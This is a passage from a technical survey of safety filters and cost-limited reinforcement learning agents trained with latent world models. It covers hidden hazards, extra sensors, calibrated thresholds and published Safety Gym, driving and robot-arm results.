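The unsafe transitions are all in cells B and C, so a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject both cells to catch them all. It then also rejects 300 of the 900 safe transitions, so the overlap is 33 per cent. A real classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, but it can't separate transitions whose latent states and actions are identical.

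In the paper's experiment, a ball has to get through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The block is visible in the images but can't be inferred from the ball's position and speed. The researchers built the three filter designs described earlier, which use the safety labels in different places, and set each filter's threshold so that it should accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions. They also tested the filters on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

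| | Frozen world model | Labels in world-model loss | Separate safety encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The frozen world model had almost completely erased the block from its latent state. Moving the block changed that state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between different scenes. The model has no image decoder, so a pixel loss can't have caused this. It learns by predicting its next latent state and inferring the action from successive states, and apparently neither task required information about the block.

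The frozen model's filter accepted only 1.8 per cent of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15.3 per cent of those that were unsafe because of the block. Most unsafe actions led into the maze walls, which the filter could avoid using only the ball's position. A filter can therefore meet its overall error limit and still miss one kind of hazard far more often.

The overlap figures need some caution because they depend on how many clusters the latent states are divided into. With twice as many clusters, the overlap fell to 84–86 per cent for the frozen model and 37 per cent for the separate encoder. The refusal rates also depend on more than missing information. A filter given the true positions of the ball and the block refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. That encoder had evidently arranged the information in a way that was easier to classify.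 The scene pairs are better evidence that the other two designs lost information about the block.

### Would a cost head keep the detail?

Training the cost head together with the world model, as SafeDreamer does, should make the encoder keep whatever the cost depends on. Mootz and colleagues provide evidence for this. They trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart and pole, adding a loss for recovering the cart's position to one encoder in each pair. They then estimated how much the true safety score, which is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends, could vary between states that the encoder failed to distinguish. The median variation fell from 0.80 to 0.03 with the extra loss, and both kinds of encoder imitated the expert controller equally well.

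But that was an easy case because the encoders received the true physical state instead of images, the extra loss had ten times the weight of the imitation loss, and every training example came with an exact position. By contrast, a cost head is usually trained on yes-or-no labels that are almost always "no".

The maze experiment is closer to this situation, and the extra loss barely helped there, perhaps partly because the block rarely caused unsafe transitions. About 17 per cent of all transitions were unsafe, but the acceptance rates imply that the block caused at most about an eighth of these, or roughly 2 per cent of all transitions. Yet the separate encoder learned to represent the block from the same recorded actions and safety labels, so the world model's other losses seem to have outweighed the safety loss.

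The comparison doesn't prove this, because the separate encoder also had a different network design and learned to predict braking time. The researchers tried only one weight for the safety loss and trained the joint model only once. Repeating the test with one network design and several weights would show whether a stronger safety loss is enough.

Object vanishing in Dreamer is further evidence against relying on a cost head. In Reacher Hard, the reward depends on touching the target, yet the first Dreamer lost the target despite its jointly trained reward head. An agent that seldom touches the target gets few rewards to learn from, and a careful agent similarly has few collisions from which to train a cost head.

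A jointly trained cost head can therefore keep a small hazard in the latent state, but only if its labels are frequent enough and its loss has enough weight. The separate encoder is the better-supported choice for a filter that checks each action from a real image, provided the image shows the hazard. It doesn't solve the problem for an actor that learns from imagined rollouts, because if the post is missing from the world model's latent state, the actor can practise driving through it without incurring a cost.

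## When the camera does not show the hazard

A separate safety encoder can recover a hazard that the world model dropped from its latent state if the camera image shows it. But a colour image doesn't show how hot a pan is, or whether an opaque bottle contains anything. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports tests of safety filters on a robot arm in both situations and distinguishes two failures.

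In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether a violation is happening now. For example, wax in a pan can already be too hot but look the same as it did a minute ago. In a prediction gap, a violation is visible once it happens, but the observations are not enough to predict it. Spilled rice is easy to see, but a picture of a bottle of rice does not show whether tilting it will spill any.

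An estimation gap affects the safety margin because a classifier cannot learn to recognise a failure from images that don't show it. With a prediction gap, the margin can be correct for every real image even when the imagined outcomes are unreliable.

A simulation in the same paper shows how badly an estimation gap can impair a filter. A car heats up inside a round hot zone, cools down outside it, and fails if its heat passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In colour images, an overheated car looks burnt only after it leaves the zone. In infrared images, a hotter car is always brighter. With a filter trained on both kinds of image, the car accelerated out of the zone before it overheated. With a filter trained only on colour images, it stayed inside, where it would overheat but never look burnt.

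### Heating wax

In the first robot experiment, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate. The researchers count the wax as too hot when its brightness in the infrared image exceeds 0.75. They steered the arm by hand to record 180 trajectories and trained Dreamer-style world models on 140 of them. In the test, the task policy holds the pan in place, so the filter has to intervene and use its fallback policy to lift the pan.

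The agent lifted the pan in all 20 trials when its filter used colour and infrared input. With colour input alone, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20. Each trial ended when the agent lifted the pan safely or the learned margin turned negative, so the wax did not necessarily overheat in all 17 failures.

The colour-only filter generally intervened early enough, at an average brightness of 0.587, well below the limit, though the spread was wide. The problem was what it did after intervening. Given the actions for lifting the pan, both world models predicted images of a rising pan, but the colour-only model also predicted that the lift would lead to a violation.

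A filter can usually tolerate a pessimistic error about one action, but here lifting is the only way to avoid failure. Once the model predicted that lifting would fail, training gave the fallback policy no incentive to lift, so the pessimistic prediction produced an unsafe policy. The error may come from the recordings, though this is conjecture. If the operators mostly lifted the pan when the wax was hot, a model that cannot observe heat could learn to associate lifting with failure.

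### Pouring rice

The second experiment uses an opaque bottle, which may contain rice, and a touch sensor that photographs how a soft pad deforms. A learned task policy proposes 16 actions at a time. A DINO-WM-type world model predicts eight future frames for these actions, and a classifier gives each frame a spill probability. If all eight probabilities are below a threshold, the robot executes half the actions and plans again. Otherwise it stops moving.

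Over 50 trials, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused spills.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can produce such low numbers. Suppose one bottle in ten is full, all bottles look alike, and a certain tilt spills rice only from a full one. The model then gives every such tilt a spill probability of 0.1, including the tilts that do spill. Spills would be exactly as frequent in its imagined outcomes as in the real ones, so there would be no drift. The robot needs information about the particular bottle it is tilting, which more images of the same kind would not provide.

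### How much a sensor reveals

Before training a filter, a designer can estimate how much an image reveals about safety. Kim and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the label Y (safe or unsafe) and the features X that the encoder computes from the image.

1. Measure the uncertainty without the image. If a share p of the images is unsafe, this is the entropy H(Y) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).
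2. Train a linear probe on the labelled images. The probe takes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability of failure.
3. Rescale the probe's outputs on separate data, so that its probabilities match the observed frequencies.
4. Measure the probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(the probability it gave to the correct label).
5. Subtract the cross-entropy from H(Y), and divide by H(Y) to get a share of the available information.

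The estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor. The probe's cross-entropy equals H(Y|X) plus the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. That divergence is never negative, so apart from sampling error, an imperfect probe can only make the estimate too low.

In the wax experiment, colour images supplied only 0.221 of the available information, compared with 0.801 for infrared, even though the probe on colour images had an accuracy of 0.870.

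Accuracy is misleading here because failures are rare. If one image in ten is unsafe, a probe that ignores the image and always gives a failure probability of 0.1 is right 90 per cent of the time. Its cross-entropy equals H(Y), which is 0.325 nats, so its information score is zero. At the same failure rate, a score of 0.221 would mean that the image reduces the uncertainty from 0.325 to 0.253 nats, and a score of 0.801 would mean a reduction to 0.065 nats.

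The simulated car gives a similar result, even with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe images:

| Images of the simulated car | Share of information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 0.182 | 0.864 | 0.738 |
| Infrared | 0.909 | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.981 | 0.976 |

Both kinds of image together reveal at least as much as infrared alone, so the slightly lower score in the last row must come from error in the estimate.

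A low score doesn't prove that the sensor is at fault, because the encoder may have discarded a visible detail or the probe may be too simple to detect it. A strong classifier trained directly on the images would be a useful extra test. The wax comparison also favours infrared because the failure labels came from the infrared images.

### Testing the memory and the rollouts

A single image may reveal little, but an RSSM's latent state also carries information from earlier images and actions. Kim and colleagues therefore gave the wax models five steps of history, a little under two seconds, and classified the resulting latent state. The colour-only model missed no failures, but safe states misclassified as unsafe made up 13.1 per cent of all states. With infrared, missed failures and false alarms together made up about 0.2 per cent.

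They then ran the models forward for 16 steps without images and compared the predicted safety with the recorded outcome.

| Share of wax predictions | Colour only | Colour and infrared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, predicted safe | 75.1% | 89.4% |
| Safe, predicted unsafe | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| Unsafe, predicted unsafe | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe, predicted safe | 1.9% | 2.0% |

Always predicting "safe" would have been more accurate than the colour-only model, whose classification the paper calls relatively accurate. Only about one outcome in ten was unsafe, so always predicting "safe" would have been right 90 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for the model. It would also have had a higher F1 score, about 0.946 against the model's 0.899.

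Infrared removed almost all the false alarms but did not reduce the missed violations. Both models missed about a fifth of the unsafe outcomes.

The training loss may explain why missing information made the wax filter overcautious. Its margin classifier averages the loss over safe and failed images separately. With one failure in ten, each failed image counts nine times as much as each safe one, so when the two look alike, labelling them "unsafe" gives a lower loss. The rice classifier used an ordinary cross-entropy loss, which leads it to predict a low spill probability when spills are rare.

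*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a theorem that agents with partial observations generally underestimate future risk. The argument takes the maximum over actions for costs as it does for rewards, as though the agent were trying to maximise cost. For an agent that minimises cost, the inequality reverses, so the theorem doesn't settle whether partial observations lead agents to underestimate or overestimate risk.

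### Infrared for training only

One remedy is to use the extra sensor only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model whose encoder receives only colour images but whose decoder has to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. To do this well, the latent state has to include an estimate of heat. The current colour image isn't enough to estimate heat, but memory can help because heat depends on what the robot has been doing with the pan.

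This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its colour features contained no more safety information than before. Its rollouts were right about 90 per cent of the time, still no better than always predicting "safe". But it correctly predicted that lifting the pan was safe, which does not require knowing the exact temperature, because the pan heats up on the plate and cools down off it whatever its starting temperature. An average score over recorded rollouts can fail to show whether a model correctly predicts the effect of the one action on which safety depends.

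The filter with an infrared camera consistently intervened just before the limit, while the filter that had infrared only during training often intervened much earlier. Intervening early is safe, but a robot that keeps lifting the pan too soon will not finish heating the wax.

Training-only sensors have a mixed record elsewhere. Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, expect extra reconstruction targets to help when the agent could infer the missing signal from its ordinary sensors, such as an object's position from an image. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with cost-limited Dreamer agents, an agent trained to reconstruct hidden information from its observations did only slightly better than one without that information, and on one set of tasks it did worse. Their own method, *PIGDreamer*, did much better. It gives the critics and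 the cost predictor hidden information during training and pulls the agent's latent state towards one inferred with that information. Without this pull, most of the gain disappeared.

*Visuo-tactile Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation with Auxiliary Tactile Dynamics Prediction* (2026) tested a robot policy with and without touch input, and with and without a training objective that predicts changes in touch:

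| Policy | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Vision only | 42.7% |
| Vision, with touch prediction in training | 42.3% |
| Vision and touch input | 33.7% |
| Vision and touch input, with touch prediction | 59.0% |

Predicting touch did not help the policy that had no touch input, presumably because the camera images showed too little about contact. But in the wax task, the robot's own actions gave the model a good indication of whether the heat was rising or falling.

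### Keeping the extra sensor

The more direct solution is to deploy the agent with a sensor that detects the hazard. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot hand around a cup. Two identical images can lead to different outcomes, because the cup will rise with the hand only if the fingers grip it. The paper's world model takes both camera and touch input. Given the same recorded actions, its error in the imagined paths of moving objects was about 33 per cent lower than that of a vision-only model, on average over five tasks, though the improvement was statistically significant in only three.

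A new sensor can also add noise. In the policy comparison above, touch input without the prediction objective lowered the success rate by nine points. *FeelWorld* (2026) found that simply combining vision and touch improved predictions around contact, but the predictions drifted over long rollouts because touch signals disturbed the visual predictions when the robot wasn't touching anything. Suppressing touch information before contact reduced the problem.

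### Calibrated caution

If the extra sensor isn't available, the designer can make the filter more cautious. Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration to do this for rice pouring. The method sets the threshold using recorded failures.

They take recorded action sequences that caused spills and note the highest spill probability the model predicted for each. They then choose a threshold low enough that at most a share α of new spill-causing sequences should fall below it and go through. They use α = 0.12 and 50 calibration trajectories. If all 50 contain a spill, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 50 probabilities. The highest predicted probability for a new spill is equally likely to take any rank among the 51 (ignoring ties), so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 6/51, or 11.8 per cent.

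The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch, so the colour-only robot has to stop whenever the predicted spill probability reaches 2 per cent. This prevents more spills but also stops many harmless motions.

The guarantee holds on average over new cases that resemble the calibration data, and with α = 0.12 it allows almost one spill-causing sequence in eight. A better world model reduces the number of safe actions the filter rejects, but it doesn't change this bound.

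The maze experiment in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* gives an idea of how large that drawback is. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the ball's position and speed, which contain no information about the block, and on the output of the separate safety encoder, which receives the camera images.

| Unsafe actions the filter may accept | Safe actions refused, position and speed only | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
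| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 55.6% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 19.9% | 7.2% |

Without information about the block, the robot can do very little under a strict limit on missed hazards. A filter with no safety information would have to reject almost every action.

### When the missing fact leaves no trace

If two situations produce the same images under the same actions, the robot's policy and filter will respond identically, even when only one situation is dangerous. Training with infrared or touch data can teach the model how common each situation is and what each action would do in it, but the robot still can't determine from the images which situation it is in.

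Both remedies can still keep the robot safe if one action is safe in every situation the camera cannot distinguish. In the cooking tasks, lifting the pan is safe whether the wax is hot or cool, and holding the bottle still is safe whether it is full or empty. But if an undetectable post could stand on either side of a moving robot that cannot brake in time, no action is safe in both cases. Lowering the threshold only hands control sooner to the fallback policy, which lacks the same information. In the simulated hot zone, the colour-only fallback policy caused the danger by keeping the car inside.

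How the hidden quantity changes also matters, as Mootz and colleagues point out in response to Kim's results. In their example, everything the filter can observe stays constant, and its safety score stays at 0.5. A hidden quantity x, which could be heat, lowers the true score to 0.5 − 0.5x. This quantity starts at 0.8 or less and changes at the rate 0.5 − ax, where a is how quickly the heat escapes.

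With a = 0.8, x never exceeds 0.8, so the true score never falls below 0.1. A safety margin of 0.4 covers the worst case even if x is not measured. With a = 0.25, x approaches 2 and the true score approaches −0.5, so the filter has to treat its constant reading of 0.5 as unsafe. With a = 0, no heat escapes and x grows without limit, so no finite margin is enough.

A mutual-information score doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures how much information is missing, not how far the hidden quantity can vary. For a real pan, a designer would also want to know the highest temperature it can reach and how long that takes. A low score may be acceptable if the hidden quantity stays within known limits and the robot can still do its job with a safety margin that covers them.

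The robot can sometimes act to find out what it doesn't know. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a controller with separate parts for reaching the goal, staying safe and gathering information, because a robot that is too uncertain about its own state can't guarantee safety. With the bottle, the robot might lift it slightly and check how much effort the arm needs before tilting it. This works only if the lift is safe and a sensor on the robot responds differently to a full bottle than to an empty one.

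## The record of safety-constrained agents trained in imagination

Researchers have tested most cost-limited, image-based agents in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, or its maintained successor, Safety-Gymnasium. A robot has to reach goals, push a box or press buttons while avoiding obstacles and marked danger zones. Each task name gives the robot, the job and the difficulty. In PointGoal2, for example, a simple robot called Point drives to goals among more obstacles than in PointGoal1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in violation adds 1 to the cost. The standard limit of 25 therefore allows violations in 2.5 per cent of steps.

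LAMBDA, from *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022), adds a cost head to a Dreamer-style agent. Safe SLAC, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022), learns a similar latent model but does not train on imagined rollouts. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned barrier function instead of a limit on total cost. SafeDreamer, introduced earlier, builds on DreamerV3.

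Three successors moved away from Safety Gym's camera images. SPOWL, from *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), uses readings from range and motion sensors. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated driver from recorded data, and *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm's policy inside a video model.

| Agent | How it predicts cost | Does the policy train on imagined rollouts? | What sets the multiplier |
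| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBDA | Yes/no classifier on the latent state | Yes, 15 steps | Imagined cost, highest of five estimates |
| Safe SLAC | Yes/no classifier on the latent state | No, on replayed real sequences | Real episode cost |
| Latent barrier | Safety predictor on the latent state | Yes | No multiplier, fixed penalty weights |
| SafeDreamer, background | Cost head | Yes, 15 steps | Imagined cost |
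| SafeDreamer, online with multiplier | Cost head | Yes, and it plans on them | Real episode cost |
| SPOWL | Several cost predictors | Partly, on short predictions along recorded actions | Estimate from learned cost critics |
| VLM-SAFE | Cost head | Yes, 16 steps | Estimated cost |
| SafeDojo | Contact probability for each proposed action | Yes, entirely | Predicted cost |

### When the model predicts half the cost

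The last column matters because a multiplier set from predictions can relax the constraint while the agent is violating it. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent's true cost is 40, but its world model predicts only half of that, or 20. With a step size of 0.01, the update rule given earlier changes the multiplier as follows:

From real cost: λ + 0.01 × (40 − 25) = λ + 0.15

From imagined cost: λ + 0.01 × (20 − 25) = λ − 0.05

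If λ starts at 1 and the estimates stay the same, the imagined cost brings λ down to zero in 20 updates. Safety then has no weight in training, although the agent exceeds its cost limit by 15 in every episode. If the model always predicts half the real cost, training tends to settle where the imagined cost is 25 and the real cost is 50.

Adjusting the multiplier using real cost corrects its size, but the actor still learns from imagined outcomes. Doubling the multiplier compensates for a model that predicts only half of the collisions of each kind. But if the model predicts collisions with pillars and none with vases, a higher multiplier only makes the robot keep further away from pillars.

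Hogewind and colleagues tried setting Safe SLAC's multiplier from its cost critic's estimates. Bias in those estimates kept the agent from learning a safe policy, and standard remedies for biased critics did not help, so they used the real cost of each training episode instead. Drift can't have caused this failure, because the critic learned from replayed real sequences. They attribute the failure to hidden information, training on data from older policies, and value updates that look only one step ahead.

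LAMBDA sets its multiplier from a deliberately pessimistic estimate of imagined cost. It samples five versions of the world model's parameters, runs imagined rollouts with each, and uses the highest of the five cost estimates. With a cost limit of 25 and estimates of 16, 18, 20, 22 and 27, the multiplier would rise even though the average is below the limit. This method fails if all five versions miss the same hazard.

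In an ablation, As and colleagues averaged the five predictions instead, and the resulting policies were less safe and earned less reward. The test doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism about cost, though, because it also removed LAMBDA's use of the highest of the five reward estimates.

SafeDreamer's background variant has another margin for error. When it updates the actor and the multiplier, it sums the cost estimates from the 15 imagined steps instead of averaging them, which makes the result 15 times as large. Huang and colleagues found that summing brought the final cost closer to zero. Summing would more than compensate for a model that predicts half the true cost, but it can't correct for a hazard whose predicted cost is zero.

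### Results under the standard limit

LAMBDA met the safety limit of 25 in all six tasks of the main Safety Gym benchmark, using 64 × 64 images from the robot's own camera. Yarden As and colleagues trained it for one million steps on the three easier tasks (PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1) and two million on the other three.

| Task | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Average cost per 1,000 training steps |
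| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

A multiplier set from imagined cost can therefore work, at least for an agent that keeps collecting real data. If LAMBDA's model had predicted only half the true cost at the end of training, the final costs should have been well above 25.

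The last column shows that in five of the six tasks, the agent's average cost during training was above the limit that its final policy met. On PointGoal1, the agent was in violation for about 34,000 of the million training steps, though one long contact can account for many of them. LAMBDA's cost rate in training averaged 47 per cent of that of PPO, which has neither a world model nor a cost limit. TRPO-Lagrangian, which has a cost limit but no world model, did slightly better at 40 per cent. But LAMBDA needed far fewer steps to learn most of the tasks.

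Safe SLAC also met the limit in five of the six tasks. On DoggoGoal1, where a four-legged robot must learn to walk, it earned much more reward than LAMBDA but ended slightly above the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made it considerably safer but reduced its reward, so Hogewind and colleagues attribute the failure to the balance between reward and safety. On PointGoal2, Safe SLAC needed about 40 per cent more data than LAMBDA to reach the same reward but then kept improving. They attribute this to LAMBDA's pessimism, which keeps it further below the limit than necessary.

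Zhan and colleagues wanted to penalise each violation, not just the total. Their barrier function B should be positive for safe latent states and negative for unsafe ones. It must also meet a condition on every predicted step, which in its simplest form, with a constant α, is

(1 + α) · B(next state) > B(current state)

With α = 0.25, the barrier value B can fall from 1 to just above 0.8 in the next state, then to just above 0.64, and so on, but it never reaches zero. If the robot is already in violation with B = −1, the next state must have B above −0.8, which moves the robot back towards safety. The actor trains on imagined rollouts and receives a fixed penalty for breaking these conditions. However, a learned predictor classifies the imagined states as safe or unsafe, so a rollout that wrongly shows clear floor will also satisfy the barrier conditions.

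The method had a lower final cost than LAMBDA and Safe SLAC in all six tasks, and a lower cost during training in all but PointGoal2. Rewards were similar. The difference in final cost is partly due to the agents' objectives, since an agent with a cost limit of 25 has little reason to go far below it. Zhan and colleagues blame the remaining violations on the single forward camera and on errors in the latent model, which did not always separate safe images from unsafe ones.

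### How close SafeDreamer came to zero

Huang and colleagues lowered the limit to 2, trained for two million steps on five image-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, and report nearly zero cost. The background variant earned about as much reward as a version of LAMBDA they retrained with the same limit, with 94.3 per cent less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which does not constrain cost. The robot had a rear view as well as a forward one in these tests, so the results are not directly comparable with the original LAMBDA scores.

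The limit is 2 instead of 0 because of errors in the cost predictions. The online planner multiplies the average predicted cost per step by the length of the episode and accepts a plan only if the result is below the limit. For a 1,000-step episode and a limit of 2, the average has to be below 0.002. One fully predicted contact in 15 steps scales up to a cost of 67, so the planner rejects the plan. But the cost head may output 0.001 even for a safe state, an error that makes the agent too cautious. That scales up to 1, which is acceptable under a limit of 2, whereas a limit of 0 would rule out every plan.

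The ablations suggest that the quality of the latent state matters a lot for safety. Without the image reconstruction loss, the cost on PointGoal1 did not fall, even though the model had a cost head. This fits the earlier evidence that a cost head alone may not keep hazards in the latent state. A larger stochastic state lowered the cost on PointGoal2. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost loss also tended to help, probably because unsafe steps are rare.

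SPOWL gives the opposite result for reconstruction. When Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder, safety did not improve and reward fell substantially. But SPOWL's sensor readings represent the obstacles in a few numbers, so its encoder doesn't have to detect a hazard among thousands of pixels.

SafeDreamer also left some cost in three further environments. In each of them, Huang and colleagues tested the background variant.

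| Environment | What counts as a violation | SafeDreamer's cost per episode | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaDrive | Collision or leaving the road | 2.2 | 14.1 for PPO with a penalty in its reward |
| FormulaOne | Hitting a barrier or fence | 0.43 | 56.4 for DreamerV3 |
| Car-Racing | A skidding wheel | 0.04 | 580.1 for DreamerV3 |

The MetaDrive result is the most worrying of these. The car reached its destination in all ten test drives, but on average it spent about two steps per drive in a collision or off the road. The road was also the same in training and testing, and only the positions of other vehicles changed. The paper doesn't explain the remaining violations in any of the three. Drift could be the cause, but so could a missed vehicle in the image, an error in the cost critic, or too little training.

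### Planning and its horizon

Results are mixed on whether planning at every step is safer than relying on a trained actor. When As and colleagues replaced LAMBDA's actor with a planner that used the same world model and rejected action sequences with predicted violations, the planner performed considerably worse. It had no critic, so it failed to find the goal when the goal was out of view. LAMBDA's actor had learned to turn around until the goal appeared.

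In the SafeDreamer paper, Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the simulator itself in place of a learned model. It looked 15 steps ahead, as SafeDreamer does, and had no critic. It still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, where some obstacles move. Drift can't explain this, because the planner's predictions came from the real dynamics. Its short horizon is the likely cause, though it also compared only 150 candidate plans per round, while SafeDreamer compared 500.

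SafeDreamer's own planner can fail in the same way if the robot must react to a hazard before it comes within the 15-step horizon, so Huang and colleagues added the multiplier and a cost critic to the online planner. Neither online planning nor the background variant was better on every task. Online planning earned more reward on PointButton1. On PointPush1, the background variant learned to push the box quickly by wedging the robot's head into a gap in it, which the planners had difficulty discovering.

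SPOWL combines a policy with planning that looks only three steps ahead. It uses a planned action only if its critics rate that action at least as high on reward as the policy's choice, and no higher on cost. More than 60 per cent of its actions came from planning, and the combination did better than planning or the policy alone.

A fixed cost limit worked badly for three-step plans. If each plan may incur a cost of up to 1, a 200-step episode can accumulate almost 70 violations. Latyshev and colleagues had to set the limit extremely low to keep the agent safe, and the agent then earned little reward. Adding a critic's estimate of long-term cost caused a different problem, because early in training the estimate was so high that the planner rejected almost everything.

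SPOWL instead compares the predicted cost of a plan with the predicted cost of following the policy. An error that doubles or halves both predictions doesn't change which is lower, so the planner is less sensitive to general underestimates of cost. An error that affects only one action can still mislead it. The policy trains against a fixed limit of 0.1 on the critics' estimates, so a general underestimate would still lower its multiplier.

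### Which failures come from the model?

The papers give direct evidence of model error in only a few cases. SafeDreamer's cost predictions were slightly above zero in safe states. In SPOWL's tests, early cost predictions were too optimistic, which Latyshev and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of violations in the data. Both are errors in predicting cost that can occur without a long rollout. When the researchers trained SPOWL's cost critics towards the lowest of several estimates, the agent committed dangerous violations. Training towards the highest made the estimates too pessimistic and hurt performance, so the researchers used the average.

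The main obstacle in PointPush1 was a blocked camera view, though its effects could easily be blamed on drift. The robot has to push a large box to a goal, and the box blocks its camera as it pushes. LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and the barrier method all earned little reward on this task. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent and changed nothing else, LAMBDA solved the task safely. SafeDreamer did well with an opaque box, but it had the additional rear view and a newer world model, and no experiment separates their effects.

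Huang and colleagues also report that Safe SLAC's cost stopped falling, which they attribute to inaccuracies in its world model. They may be right if they mean its latent state lacked information about hazards. Imagination drift, in the sense used here, can't be the cause because Safe SLAC's policy did not train on imagined rollouts. Its critic could also be a cause, given the bias Hogewind and colleagues found.

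Drift is only one possible cause of most of the remaining violations. The papers report real costs but do not compare them with the costs the model predicted for the same actions. Recording both at every multiplier update would take little extra work for an agent that still acts in the environment. A persistent gap would show whether the model was relaxing the constraint, but further tests would be needed to determine whether the encoder, the dynamics or the cost head was responsible.

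### An independent re-run of SafeDreamer

Latyshev and colleagues trained SafeDreamer for five million steps as a comparison for SPOWL. Both agents received range and motion readings instead of images.

| Task | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 | 0 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
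| PointButton1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 | 0 | 31.3 | 1.0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 | 0 | 19.0 | 0.3 |

SafeDreamer's zero-violation results are less impressive than they look because the robot starts every episode in a safe place and can avoid violations by standing still, as Huang and colleagues point out. On DoggoGoal1 and PointButton1, SafeDreamer earned almost no reward. Its results on PointGoal2 and CarGoal1 are better evidence that it could make some progress without violations.

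Costs on PointGoal1 and PointPush1 varied widely between runs. On PointPush1 the mean was 7.3, with a spread of 10.4. Three runs with costs of 0, 0 and 22 would produce these figures, so the average may combine some safe runs with one very unsafe one. For a robot meant for deployment, this variation could matter more than the average cost.

The re-run doesn't refute the image-based results. Huang and colleagues tested sensor readings on only two tasks. They also modified the readings to make the model easier to learn, and calculated cost from the reconstructed readings instead of using the cost head. Differences in set-up could explain much of the gap. In a seventh task, with a four-legged Ant robot, SafeDreamer could not start collecting data because its software requires episodes longer than 16 steps and the Ant's episodes can end sooner. The experiments with SPOWL, VLM-SAFE and SafeDojo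 do not repeat SafeDreamer's image-based tests.

The re-run also shows how much cost an agent can incur before it becomes safe. SafeDreamer finished with zero cost on CarGoal1 but averaged about 13 per 1,000 steps over all of training. SPOWL averaged about 11 on the same task.

### Driving and robot arms

VLM-SAFE learns to drive from a fixed set of recordings, so it has no new real episodes for setting its multiplier. Its world model is DreamerV3 with extra heads that predict a cost and a safety score between 0 and 1. Before training, a vision-language model assigns the safety score to each recorded camera image. The cost combines collision risk, time to collision, distance to other vehicles and lane departure, so the cost head learns from much more than rare crashes.

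Qu and colleagues tested VLM-SAFE in the CARLA driving simulator on overhead images that also showed the planned route and the other vehicles' intentions. VLM-SAFE had the highest average driving score in five of six task groups and the lowest cost in three. Some of the gains are small compared with the variation. On the four-lane road, for example, VLM-SAFE scored 272 with a spread of 140, while ordinary DreamerV3 scored 249 with a spread of 181.

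The paper warns that inaccurate rollouts can lead to unsafe actions, especially early in training, and proposes the safety score as a remedy. But the agent reads this score from the imagined state, so the score has the same weakness as the barrier method's safety predictor. The score also applies to a whole state, not to individual actions, so it reduces how strongly the agent pursues reward in risky situations without changing which action has the highest estimated reward. The agent still depends on its cost estimates to tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

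SafeDojo applies a cost limit to a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The policy trains entirely inside a video world model, which predicts eight steps at a time. Before each block of eight, a safety head estimates the probability of contact at each step from the current latent context and the proposed actions. This context comes from a real image for the first block, but later blocks depend on generated video. *SafeDojo* describes how errors accumulate as the model conditions on its own imperfect frames. Occasional training on frozen video is meant to make the model more tolerant of these errors.

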